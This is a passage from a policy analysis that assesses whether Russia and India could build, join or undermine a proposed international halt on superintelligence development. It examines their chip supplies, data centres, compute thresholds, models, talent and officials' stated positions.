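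Russia's power shortage limits commercial growth much more than it would limit a single large training cluster, because commercial demand is concentrated where power is short. About three-quarters of commercial capacity is in the Moscow region, where NF Group puts the shortfall at 200 to 300 MW, according to ServerNews' *NF Group*. Building costs have risen by a factor of 2 to 2.5, partly because of sanctions. A new grid connection can take up to three years, according to Kommersant's *ИИ обеспечит около 70% прироста энергопотребления дата-центров в России*. The deputy energy minister, Pyotr Konyushenko, wants investors to build their own generating capacity, according to TASS's *Grid-connected data center capacity in Russia reaches 5 GW*. If the government cared more about one large training cluster than about Moscow's cloud customers, it could put the cluster next to a power station in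 another region, but it would still have to find the chips.

### Chips since the sanctions

Even before 2022 Russia made few advanced chips, and TSMC manufactured some of the best that Russian firms designed. After the invasion the United States banned sales of advanced semiconductors to Russia, including foreign products made with American equipment or software. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stopped their exports, and TSMC stopped deliveries.

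Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Over the same period, the share of these imports that came from China and Hong Kong rose from about 22% to 92%.

The two figures together suggest that China's share rose because other suppliers' deliveries fell much further than China's, not because China replaced the West. For every 100 units Russia imported before the war, 22 came from China and Hong Kong. In 2024 it imported 16, about 15 of them from there, so Chinese deliveries fell by about a third on this measure. The Atlantic Council notes that the trade data leave out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall in total imports was probably smaller than 84%.

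Smuggled chips reach Russia. In December 2025 the Russian firm Delta Computers presented its Delta Sprut XL as the country's most powerful AI platform. The Ukrainian analyst Leonid Sokolov points out in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that its data sheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200s. The United States bans the export of both to Russia. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so one fully equipped Sprut XL would exceed the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep undeclared.

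Russia gets small components much more easily than data-centre chips. CSIS examined 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones and found that more than half came from US-based companies and fewer than 9% from Chinese ones. Most were ordinary commercial electronics that distributors sell in huge numbers. A training cluster needs thousands of identical, expensive chips that few companies sell and that sanctions officials watch closely. The Journal reported that, according to analysts, Russians can buy AI chips through China or Central Asia. But Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now working in London, told the paper that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale".

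In May 2026, during Putin's two-day visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said on state television that the bank hoped to run GigaChat, its main AI model, on Chinese processors. He did not name any, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, he most likely meant Huawei's Ascend 950 family, of which ByteDance alone had already ordered $5.6 billion worth. The family's 950PR chip is better suited to running models than to training them, and Huawei did not expect to ship the training version before the last quarter of 2026.

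Russia needs few AI chips by Chinese standards. Less than 2% of Huawei's 2026 output, as estimated by Epoch AI, would equal 15,000 H100s, so Beijing could meet Russia's whole 2030 target by ordering Huawei to give one customer priority. No report shows that it has done so, although Sberbank is a strong candidate to be the first foreign customer China would want to please. If China does start supplying Russia, it could later stop.

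Russian factories offer no alternative this decade. The Wall Street Journal and Sokolov report a plan to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a technology that dates from 2011. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 65 nanometres, some 25 years behind the leaders. Even at 28 nanometres, Russia would be well behind China's SMIC. In January 2026 Sberbank bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, but Element mainly makes chips for weapons and industry.

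### Ukraine's strikes on data centres in October 2026

Yandex could not upgrade its supercomputers, and in October 2026 it lost the use of them. Ukrainian drones struck five Russian data centres in eleven days. The dates and places below come from an Associated Press report published by Independent en Español as *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*.

| Date | Place | Owner or user | AI hardware there |
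|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| 9 October | Kaluga region | Yandex | None of the three supercomputers |
| 11 October | Vladimir region | Yandex | Galushkin |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | The bank's AI hub |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Unknown |

A fire completely shut down the Sasovo site, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), though nobody was hurt. Taxi rides, payments and online orders failed across the country, and some courts postponed hearings. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three within four days. It restored most of its main cloud services within days by moving them to its other sites.

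Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centres first, and since 23 September its strikes had damaged or destroyed those of at least eight companies. Ukraine did not officially claim the Sasovo strike at the time, but Geekweek's *Potężne superkomputery AI pod ostrzałem. Ukraińskie drony uderzyły w serwery Yandex* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said that day that Ukraine always answers in kind. The Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies the defence industry, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* could not establish which of the two Ukraine meant to hit. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir make the factory a less convincing explanation.

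Yandex and the science publication T-invariant disagree about what happened to the supercomputers. On 26 October Yandex announced that all three had survived undamaged, that it had already moved them to new sites, and that they would go back to training language models, but it gave no restart date. T-invariant reported that soot had entered the racks, because Yandex cools its servers with outside air, and had caused widespread short circuits, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of its investigation. T-invariant expected the cleaning to take up to half a year and the replacement of damaged A100s to take years.

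Yandex has commercial and political reasons to understate the damage, and a Ukrainian outlet has reasons to exaggerate it. Satellite images showed severe damage to the data centres, but a burnt roof is poor evidence of the condition of the chips below. The experts whom the Associated Press interviewed mostly expected repairs to take months or years. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, doubted that much of the equipment could have survived the soot. Moving a supercomputer in under three weeks doesn't show that it works. The restart will be better evidence, and until then Russia's three best-documented AI machines add nothing to its computing power.

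Russia's approach to digital sovereignty made the strikes easier. Companies must store their data inside the country, and the new law requires sovereign and national models to run there too. Ukraine keeps copies of critical data on servers in allied European countries, while a Russian developer who follows the rules has to keep everything within reach of Ukrainian drones. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia doesn't have enough air defence to cover its whole territory. Klimarev expects Russian companies to rent computing power in Europe, where it would be safer from drones but foreign governments could switch it off.

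Iranian drones have also hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon said in September 2026 that it could not restore access to what two of them held. A cheap, lightly armed drone can therefore disable an AI site for months. This matters for a halt because MIRI's draft allows force as a last resort against a holdout. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and a coalition would have to weigh Russia's nuclear weapons before attacking sites there.

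### Models, money and people

Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Putin, said in November 2026 that Russia was leading in AI "alongside the USA and China", though its models were perhaps 6 to 12 months behind, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. The claim has some basis, because Russia is one of the few countries with companies that develop their own large language models. Sberbank makes GigaChat, and Yandex makes YandexGPT and the Alice assistant. Russian officials also say that domestic models understand Russian culture and history better than foreign ones.

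Russian users seem to prefer foreign models. On the Russian-language version of the Arena ranking, where people vote between anonymous answers, the best Russian model was in 25th place in December 2025, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, even though Russian developers ought to have an advantage in their own language. Sberbank has since released GigaChat Ultra, which has a reasoning mode, so that result may understate Russia's current position. A government-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics put Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to Sokolov, who took the estimate from the centre's website in December 2025. The state has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

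The compute figures fit the centre's estimate better than Oreshkin's. In the last section, each doubling of a compute gap added a little over three months of delay. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a thousand times as much as Yandex's three supercomputers had before the strikes. That gap is ten doublings, which implies a delay of about two years and eight months. The method is crude and ignores any hardware Yandex and Sberbank have not disclosed. But Oreshkin's estimate of 6 to 12 months would put Russia almost level with China, which has at least a few hundred times more compute.

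Oreshkin may still be roughly right about what some Russian products can do, because Russian developers often start from foreign models. The Wall Street Journal reported that some leading Russian models are based on Chinese open-source ones. CSIS describes a strategy of adapting open-weight Western models, such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese ones, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. A Russian product built on a recent Chinese model can be almost as good as the original. This shows that Russian engineers can adapt a model, but not whether they could train one like it.

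The new law has a protected "national" category for models with foreign parts, which suggests that Russian developers cannot easily train competitive models from scratch. In a halt, American and Chinese companies would stop releasing stronger models, and Russian developers would have to improve the old ones themselves with whatever chips they had. They might also try to steal the trained weights of a better model.

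Russia's AI industry is also short of money. Russian AI companies attracted about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. The comparison exaggerates Russia's weakness a little, since Sberbank and Yandex pay for their models from their own profits, and Stromov calls AI the most capital-intensive investment in Yandex's history. But with so little venture funding, hardly anyone outside those two companies can pay for a different approach. War spending also competes with research for public money. Russia spent 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China.

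Russia may find lost workers harder to replace than lost hardware. By official figures, at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not returned, and the Labour Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers have left. That is one emigrant's guess, and the official figures don't count AI researchers separately. Putin maintains that Russian researchers are among the most cited in the field.

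The plan to train 15,500 specialists a year would make up for the number of specialists lost, but not for their experience. Few graduates anywhere have worked on a large training run, and Russia has no computer on which they could learn to do one. Russia would also be a poor refuge for foreign researchers who wanted to escape a halt, because it has few chips, the state would check their models' values, and their data centre would be at risk of air raids.

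### What Russia says about limits

Putin made his clearest statement on restrictions in the same November speech. He said Russia should protect the state, its critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses without excessive bans or attempts to block technologies, which was "simply impossible to do". He was talking about rules inside Russia, including the use of foreign models by employees, and nobody had offered him a treaty, so the statement is weaker evidence that he would reject a halt than it first appears. He also wanted the government to decide which actions AI agents must not take without human supervision, and to introduce insurance against their errors.

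Putin spoke mostly about the danger of people using AI to do harm. He mentioned a surge of AI-assisted cyberattacks in October and the military use of AI, which he called a more powerful instrument "in human hands". MIRI's case for a halt rests on the possibility that superintelligence would escape human control, which is not among the main points of the speech as TASS and Sputnik reported them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a government that understands this danger to stop voluntarily, but there is little sign yet that Putin sees it.

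In September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov objected in October, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He called the change a departure from the principle that humans must keep control over significant decisions, and he saw it as part of an American effort to win the AI race and dominate the technology. Trump uses the phrase for AI in general, so Alimov's objection is not clear evidence of how Russia would respond to a ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

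Not everyone in Moscow shares Alimov's dislike of the term. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's investment envoy, wrote on 24 November that Russia had the world's cheapest and most abundant energy "for SI", the American abbreviation. Two days later he told the AI Journey conference that Chinese and even American partners were interested in joint projects, including data centres. Dmitriev wants American business in Russia, while Alimov was defending a diplomatic position. Either might be the better guide to how Russia would negotiate.

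Alimov is more informative on procedure than on vocabulary. He wants AI cooperation to rest on the UN Charter, the sovereign equality of states and non-interference in their internal affairs. A General Assembly committee has approved a Russian resolution on AI. In May 2026 Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that called for closer cooperation on AI and supported China's proposal for a global AI governance body.

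MIRI's draft would be hard to reconcile with these principles. Russia would start without a seat on the Executive Council, and would have to let American and Chinese inspectors veto training runs on its soil. Russia would probably find the treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book easier to accept, since it gives each permanent member of the Security Council a seat. A Chinese-sponsored global body might suit Moscow even better, if Russia helped to set it up. The Russian government would still have to let inspectors into its data centres, including military ones, and no Russian statement suggests that it would agree to this.

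### Competitor, spoiler or follower

On present evidence, Russia isn't a competitor. It could probably still break the Strict Threshold, since that takes only about 1,000 H100s, and Sberbank and others may have more chips than they have disclosed. A superintelligence project would need far more chips, and Russia has no reliable way to get them.

Russia could more easily undermine an agreement than outbuild its members. It might refuse to join until the West lifted its sanctions, or sell uncontrolled models to governments that resented American and Chinese inspectors. It could also run a small secret programme. CSIS stresses that outsiders can see little of Russia's classified military work, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that intelligence services would find a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site could not build a frontier model from scratch in any reasonable time, but suspicion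 that one existed might make other members doubt that the halt was holding, especially if Russia had refused inspections.

China has the most influence over which of these Russia chooses. Sberbank wants Chinese processors, Russian developers build on Chinese models, and nearly all of Russia's recorded AI-chip imports come from China and Hong Kong. If China signed a halt and enforced the presumption against selling chips to non-members, Russia would lose its main chip supplier and its best source of new models at once. Russia already supports China's plan for a global AI body. It would probably follow China into a halt, though it would ask for something in return.

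Russia would be reluctant to follow China into a halt. Mint, relaying New York Times reporting from AI Journey, describes unease in Russia about relying too much on Chinese technology. Putin's warning about someone else's finger on the button concerned Western companies, but it applies equally to Huawei. A Russian government that felt abandoned by Beijing might therefore hoard chips and continue developing AI on its own, though it would start from a very small stock.

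A deal with Washington could change this faster than anything Russia does at home. American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators resumed talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 November 2026, after a nine-month break. If a settlement lifted the chip sanctions and Russia could borrow the money, it could buy more compute in a single order than it planned to have by 2030. Russia would still have those chips if a halt followed, so the United States would have to decide during the peace talks whether to allow such sales.

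## India: a national AI programme aimed at use, not the frontier

India can buy the chips that Russia has to smuggle. The first round of tenders under its national AI programme lined up more than 14,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, about as much computing power as Russia hopes to have by 2030. Indian officials say they want AI that works in Indian languages and is useful to farmers, clinics and small firms, and that they don't want to race anyone. So far they have struggled to find users for the chips.

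### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the programme, called the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion at late-2026 exchange rates) over five years. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44% of it is for compute and 19% for foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt. Another 19% is for financing start-ups, and 0.2%, or about $2 million, is for "Safe & Trusted AI". Google's owner, Alphabet, expects to invest around $200 billion in 2026, which is equivalent to the Mission's whole five-year budget about every two days.

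The government has spent far less than it promised. In the financial year to March 2025 it spent about $2 million. For the following year it set aside 20 billion rupees and then cut that to 8 billion, and for the year to March 2027 it budgeted 10 billion. Even if it spends all of this, it will have used less than a fifth of the promised money after three of the programme's five years.

The Mission has made the most progress on compute. Companies bid to import GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and rent them to approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The state pays part of the price, leaving users to pay about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour on average. Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW* counts 38,231 GPUs from 14 companies, and by June 2026 the total had passed 45,000. Abhishek Singh, who runs the Mission, said earlier in 2026 that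 the total could reach 100,000 by the end of the year. It will probably fall short, because the bidding round under way in October was for only 10,000 more.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the first round covered 18,693 of these GPUs, including 12,896 H100s, 1,480 H200s, and AMD's MI325 and MI300X. Bidders have also offered chips from Intel, Amazon and Google, some of them much weaker. The lowest bid for an hour on Intel's Gaudi 2 was 57 rupees, compared with about 140 for an H100.

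The Financial Express's November 2026 review of the Mission describes no second phase. But in July the government approved a second phase of its semiconductor programme, with about twelve times the Mission's budget.

### What the state's GPU-hours could train

By the end of July 2026 the government had allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects. If every chip were an H100 at 40% use, as in the earlier calculations, each would do 1.44×10^18 useful operations an hour, and the whole allocation would come to about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. That is thirteen times the Strict Threshold in MIRI's draft and about 3% of the compute Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. The true figure is lower, perhaps by a third or more, because the chips are of mixed types.

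No single project has that much. The average one received 39,000 hours, or at most 5.7×10^22 FLOP. If a team used all of that on one training run, it would need the inspectors' consent under MIRI's draft. Many of the 237 teams probably only run existing models or adapt them slightly, so most would never need consent.

The 9.3 million hours may also leave out most of the compute for the large models. Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push* reports that the government had approved 1.62 billion rupees of computing for one start-up, Soket AI, by February 2026. At 140 rupees an hour, that would buy 11.6 million H100 hours, more than all 237 projects received in total. Either the published total excludes such grants, or Soket had used only part of its grant by July.

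At these prices, an Indian developer could break a halt cheaply. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $1 million at the Mission's lowest bid. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 350 million H100-hours and cost about 49 billion rupees, slightly more than the Mission's five-year compute budget.

The chips are mostly idle. All 45,000 working together could supply 9.3 million hours in under nine days. The research firm Rhodium Group, quoted by Financial Express, found in October that nearly 80% of the GPUs were unused. Rhodium says this is because India's large IT companies prefer global clouds, few Indian start-ups train models, and most AI products Indians use are foreign and run on foreign servers. Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that the state is subsidising the one input that gets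 cheaper anyway. He would rather it paid for data in India's many languages.

A senior official told Business Standard that the government was likely to encourage the companies to sell their spare capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates. That is sensible industrial policy, but during a halt it would let foreign developers continue banned work on thousands of rented GPUs, unless India joined the halt and checked what customers were doing. The new American rule on rented compute covers firms from countries under arms embargo, so it would not stop developers from elsewhere.

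### Data centres on Indian soil

The Mission's GPUs are only part of the AI compute in India. Construction World puts the country's total data-centre capacity at about 1,500 MW in 2025, four times as much as in 2020. According to Rhodium, hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) account for roughly 60% of capacity, and centres that serve only Indian organisations for less than 13%. If those shares apply to the 1,500 MW, hyperscalers have about 900 MW and centres that serve only Indian organisations less than 200 MW. Most of this capacity runs ordinary websites and business software, so these figures can't be converted directly into a number of AI chips.

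Yotta, a Mumbai company, seems to be the largest Indian owner of GPUs. Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, claimed in February 2026 that it had 60% to 70% of India's GPU capacity, according to a CNBC report that Vietnam Star republished. He probably did not count the American cloud companies' own chips.

Much bigger sites are planned. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a hub in Andhra Pradesh, on the south-east coast, and Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion. Enki AI, an energy-research site, describes the Google project as a gigawatt-scale joint investment with the Indian conglomerate Adani. Adani itself plans 5 GW of data centres by 2035. Mukesh Ambani's Reliance is building a campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat that is meant to reach 3 GW. According to Multibagg AI, an investment site, Reliance expected the first 120 MW in the second half of 2026.

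The table below shows what each of these could do in a halt, again assuming 40% use and 1.4 kW for each H100. The first row is a state-owned machine that the government has ordered, apparently for Delhi. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives its speed as 1.1 exaflops. That equals about 1,100 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit precision, which makers of AI computers usually quote, and far more if it is for 64-bit.

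| Chips | Who controls them | Size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine on order | Indian government | 1,100 | 26 days | 36 years |
| H100s and H200s from the first tender | Indian companies | 14,400 | 2 days | 2.8 years |
| All Mission GPUs in June 2026, counted as H100s | Indian companies | 45,000 | 15 hours | 11 months |
| First 120 MW at Jamnagar, if filled with H100s | Reliance | 86,000 | 8 hours | 5.5 months |
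| Google's hub, if it has 1 GW of H100s | Google and Adani | 700,000 | 1 hour | 3 weeks |

The second and third rows overstate what India could do now, because the GPUs are in several cities and belong to more than a dozen companies. Someone would have to gather them in one place and connect them before they could train one model efficiently. The last two rows depend on buildings that may be late and on chips that the US government may not allow. But if Reliance or Google builds what it has announced, a single Indian site will have more AI compute than the whole national programme. Google would control its chips through its own software and would be subject to American law, though an Indian government that defied a halt could try to seize them.

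### Sarvam, BharatGen and what counts as home-built

The Mission supports 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 large and eight small. The best known come from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that has built language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). BharatGen, a government-backed project, makes multilingual models. Sweta Kumari writes in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that other teams are working on speech, video, healthcare and AI agents. Gupta says that most of the Indian models launched at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 were trained in Yotta's data centres.

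Investors and the state are both funding this work. Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and the government is to take 1% to 2% of the company in return for subsidised compute, as Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports. The government is also putting $21 million into Soket, nearly four-fifths of the company's first funding round. These are large sums for Indian start-ups, but Safe Superintelligence, an American company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion when it had ten employees. If India signed a halt, it would be restricting companies the state had invested in.

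Soket's EKA-1, which the IT ministry unveiled in November 2026, is the easiest Indian model to compare with MIRI's limits because the size of its training run is public. Soket trained the 26-billion-parameter model on 7.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so EKA-1 needed about 1.2×10^24 FLOP if it uses all its parameters for each token. That would put this state-supported model, designed for mathematics, coding and reasoning, just above the Strict Threshold.

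The same rule gives only a wide range for Sarvam's larger model. If Sarvam used as much text as Soket, training would have needed 4.7×10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3. But many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If Sarvam's uses a tenth, training would have needed about 5×10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold. An inspector would therefore need to know what fraction of its parameters a model uses for each token, as well as its size.

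On these figures the Indian models are a long way behind. Grok 4's training run was more than 400 times the size of EKA-1's. Leading developers were already doing runs of about that size, 10^24 FLOP, in 2021 and 2022, so by run size EKA-1 is about four years behind Grok 4, which came out in mid-2025. The leaders have advanced since then. The gap in ability may be smaller, because a run of EKA-1's size achieves more with today's methods than it did in 2021 or 2022. In *India leads in AI adoption, but can it lead in AI expertise?*, Siddharth Savyasachi Malu, Sourak Nath and Deb Narayan Barik say that India has yet to produce a truly novel model and mention complaints that performance does not match cost.

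They also cite reports that one well-known Indian model is a fine-tuned version of European models, meaning existing models trained further, although its developers said they had built it from scratch. The three authors see some good in this, since it would show that Indian engineers can take apart and rebuild models such as China's Qwen and DeepSeek. They are less sure what Indian researchers can add to such models.

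Whether a team has trained a model from scratch matters for a halt because a team that has only fine-tuned models has not shown that it could manage a large training run alone. EKA-1 is better evidence of that skill, if Soket's account of the training is right. So are Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, two small models that the company ZenteiQ trained from scratch. But ZenteiQ used Google's AI chips through Google's cloud, so it depended on a foreign supplier that could have cut off access at any time.

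Sarvam says it plans a model with a trillion parameters, which could still fall well short of the frontier. If the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens and the model used a twentieth of its parameters for each token, the run would take 4.5×10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the model used all its parameters for each token, the run would take 9×10^25 FLOP, or 18%. India has enough chips for either run, and MIRI's draft would ban both.

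### Many engineers, few frontier researchers

India employs more than six million people in technology and AI, and it is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. AI engineers make up no more than 4% of its technology workers, compared with up to 8% in more mature economies, according to a Deloitte report cited in Mint's *Low talent costs and skill gaps slow enterprise AI adoption in India*. Even 4% of six million would be 240,000 people, but most AI engineers connect existing models to business software, which is very different from training a frontier model.

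The Mission has not yet done much to train researchers. Malu and colleagues report that its fellowships had gone to 159 undergraduates against a target of 8,000. Multinational companies employ about 2.36 million people at their own technology centres in India, so many of the country's best engineers work for foreign employers without emigrating.

Most of the Indian researchers a superintelligence project would need have gone abroad. Ashish Vaswani earned his first degree in India and made his career in the United States. He was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many other Indian-born researchers work at American labs and universities. Indian start-ups have much less money and compute, so the country has little to offer these researchers at present.

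A halt would change this, because some of those researchers would lose the work they had emigrated to do if American labs stopped frontier work. India would be a natural place to return to. It has family ties, English-speaking universities and idle GPUs, and its data centres are not being bombed, so it would be a far more attractive host than Russia. MIRI's "do-not-assist" duties would forbid returning citizens of member states from continuing banned research, but if India stayed outside the agreement, it would be hard to stop an Indian citizen from going home to continue it.

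### Imported chips and the plan for an Indian GPU

Jitin Prasada, a minister of state, told Parliament in August 2026 that India relied on "globally sourced GPUs". India has easier access to them than Russia or China. It joined Pax Silica in February, and Washington did not add it to the licence list in November. But this access depends on American goodwill. It would end if India refused a halt that Washington supported, and India could not replace the chips.

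Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) describes the second phase of India's semiconductor programme, which provides about $14 billion for chip design, factories, packaging, and the materials and equipment they need. In October 2026 India had two chip plants in production, and both only assembled and tested chips made in other countries. Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial factory for making chips from silicon wafers at Dholera in Gujarat, with help from ASML. The factory is meant to eventually process 50,000 wafers a month.

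An Indian GPU is much further off. On 4 November S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's senior civil servant, said developing one would take about 24 months, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *Индия намерена создать собственный GPU за 2 года* (2026). The government has not named a designer, manufacturer or technology partner. India's processor families, SHAKTI and VEGA, are general-purpose designs unsuited to training AI. One VEGA chip from 2024 runs at up to 100 megahertz, has 26 kilobytes of memory and is meant for sensors and wearable devices.

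If the ministry keeps to its schedule, India will have a finished chip design in late 2028, but it will still need a factory advanced enough to make the chip and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea or the United States. China has worked on this for far longer and still can't make enough memory for its own AI chips. An embargo at any time this decade would leave India with only the GPUs it had already imported.

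### "No reason" to pause

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress on the most powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. When reporters asked whether India would slow down too, IT ministry sources told the Press Trust of India news agency on 21 September that it would not. One source said, "We are not at the frontier end of it," and saw no reason to pause any Indian research, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The sources added that India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models. They took the safety concerns seriously and said the ministry was tightening the rules for reporting incidents in which AI agents exceed their tasks.

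Unnamed officials said this in answer to a question about Indian research, so it isn't a formal position on a treaty, but it is consistent with other official policy. The government's Economic Survey for 2026 set out a "frugal AI" path that puts applications ahead of frontier models that need a lot of compute, according to Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026). Vincent Belinga, a senior economist at the World Bank, similarly advised India in October to spread existing applications and invest in frontier capabilities only selectively.

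Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, has said that AI needs regulation and that its safety is harder to imagine than the safety of a physical technology such as nuclear power. In October he promised a consultation paper on domestic AI rules within a month, covering safety, cybersecurity and the distribution of benefits, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*.

Most of the Indian analysts whom the Singapore broadcaster CNA interviewed for *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* discussed how fast India should adopt AI, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded a research institute in India, said that restraint at home would only hold back Indian firms, because foreign companies would still sell AI to Indians. The country's IT and business-services industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and its clients already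 expect AI to make the work faster and cheaper. Venkatesan's argument is a good one against an Indian ban on adoption, but it has little force against MIRI's proposed halt, which would leave existing models in use.

Others object to a slowdown for reasons that would also apply to a halt. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and wants India to keep its options open instead of being caught between the United States and China. He would fund basic research across many fields and not try to match frontier budgets. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of Sarvam, wants India to go faster. He calls AI a "weapon system" that rogue actors could use, and says India needs its own defences. His company would benefit from that policy, but the argument could persuade a government that would never race for commercial reasons.

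Two commentators want India to take up superintelligence itself. One of them, Ajay Kumar, in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), proposes rules that grow stricter as a system reaches set capability levels, as biosafety rules do for dangerous pathogens. He also wants India to bring together countries outside the US–China rivalry and press the two powers towards common principles. He expects AI to keep advancing, so his plan is mostly about governing it.

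Mithun MK goes further in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). He argues that India should open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pause with outside inspectors and a fixed review date. He says India would have to pair the restraint with wider access to AI, public-interest computing and systems in local languages, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

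### The BRICS declaration

MK was responding to the BRICS summit that India had just hosted in New Delhi on 12 September 2026. BRICS is a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders adopted a declaration that treats AI mainly as an opportunity for growth. According to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access* (2026), they called for wider access to AI resources, international cooperation to keep AI safe and reliable, and a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". They also committed to carrying out a statement on AI governance from their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro.

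In the 2025 statement, BRICS leaders said global AI rules should respect sovereignty, operate under national regulations and the UN Charter, and meet the needs of the Global South. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reported that they also supported open-source AI and technology sharing. Russia's Alimov appealed to sovereignty and the Charter a month after the New Delhi summit, so India and Russia now use the same diplomatic language on AI, though for different purposes. India also belongs to Pax Silica and wants American investment.

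The 2026 declaration, as Mint and The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) describe it, contains nothing that would limit frontier development. This does not show that the members jointly rejected a halt, since summit declarations contain what every member will accept and nobody reported that a halt was discussed. The commitment to share technology would still conflict with the chip and research controls in MIRI's draft, and China, which signed the declaration, would have to enforce those controls against its BRICS partners.

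### Would India refuse a halt?

India has not publicly rejected an agreement to stop superintelligence. The ministry argues that India can carry on with AI because the danger lies with frontier models, which India does not build. A government that believes this could accept a ban on superintelligence with little change to its own plans, at least if the ban covered only frontier models.

MIRI's limits start far below what the ministry means by the frontier. They would cover EKA-1, on the estimate above, and Sarvam's next model. India could still pursue most of its stated aims. Under the limit on further training, an Indian team could train an existing 100-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion more tokens, even if the model used every parameter for each token. That is a lot of text for teaching it Indian languages and law. Services for schools, hospitals and tax offices could keep running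 on existing models.

Indian officials would have more trouble with the inequality. American and Chinese companies would keep their best models, India would have to stop with much weaker ones, and no Indian would sit on the first Executive Council or be among the inspectors with a veto. Chinese inspectors would be especially hard to accept, since Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed border in 2020. India has also long rejected such bargains. It refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the ground that it divided states into haves and have-nots.

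Dependence on foreign models makes the inequality worse. Kumari mentions that some AI companies restricted access to some of their models in India. Krishnan has warned that proprietary foreign models can learn from Indian data, and he wants to use open-weight models to preserve what he calls India's strategic autonomy. A halt would stop the supply of new open-weight models, leaving India dependent on older ones or on foreign companies that could refuse service.

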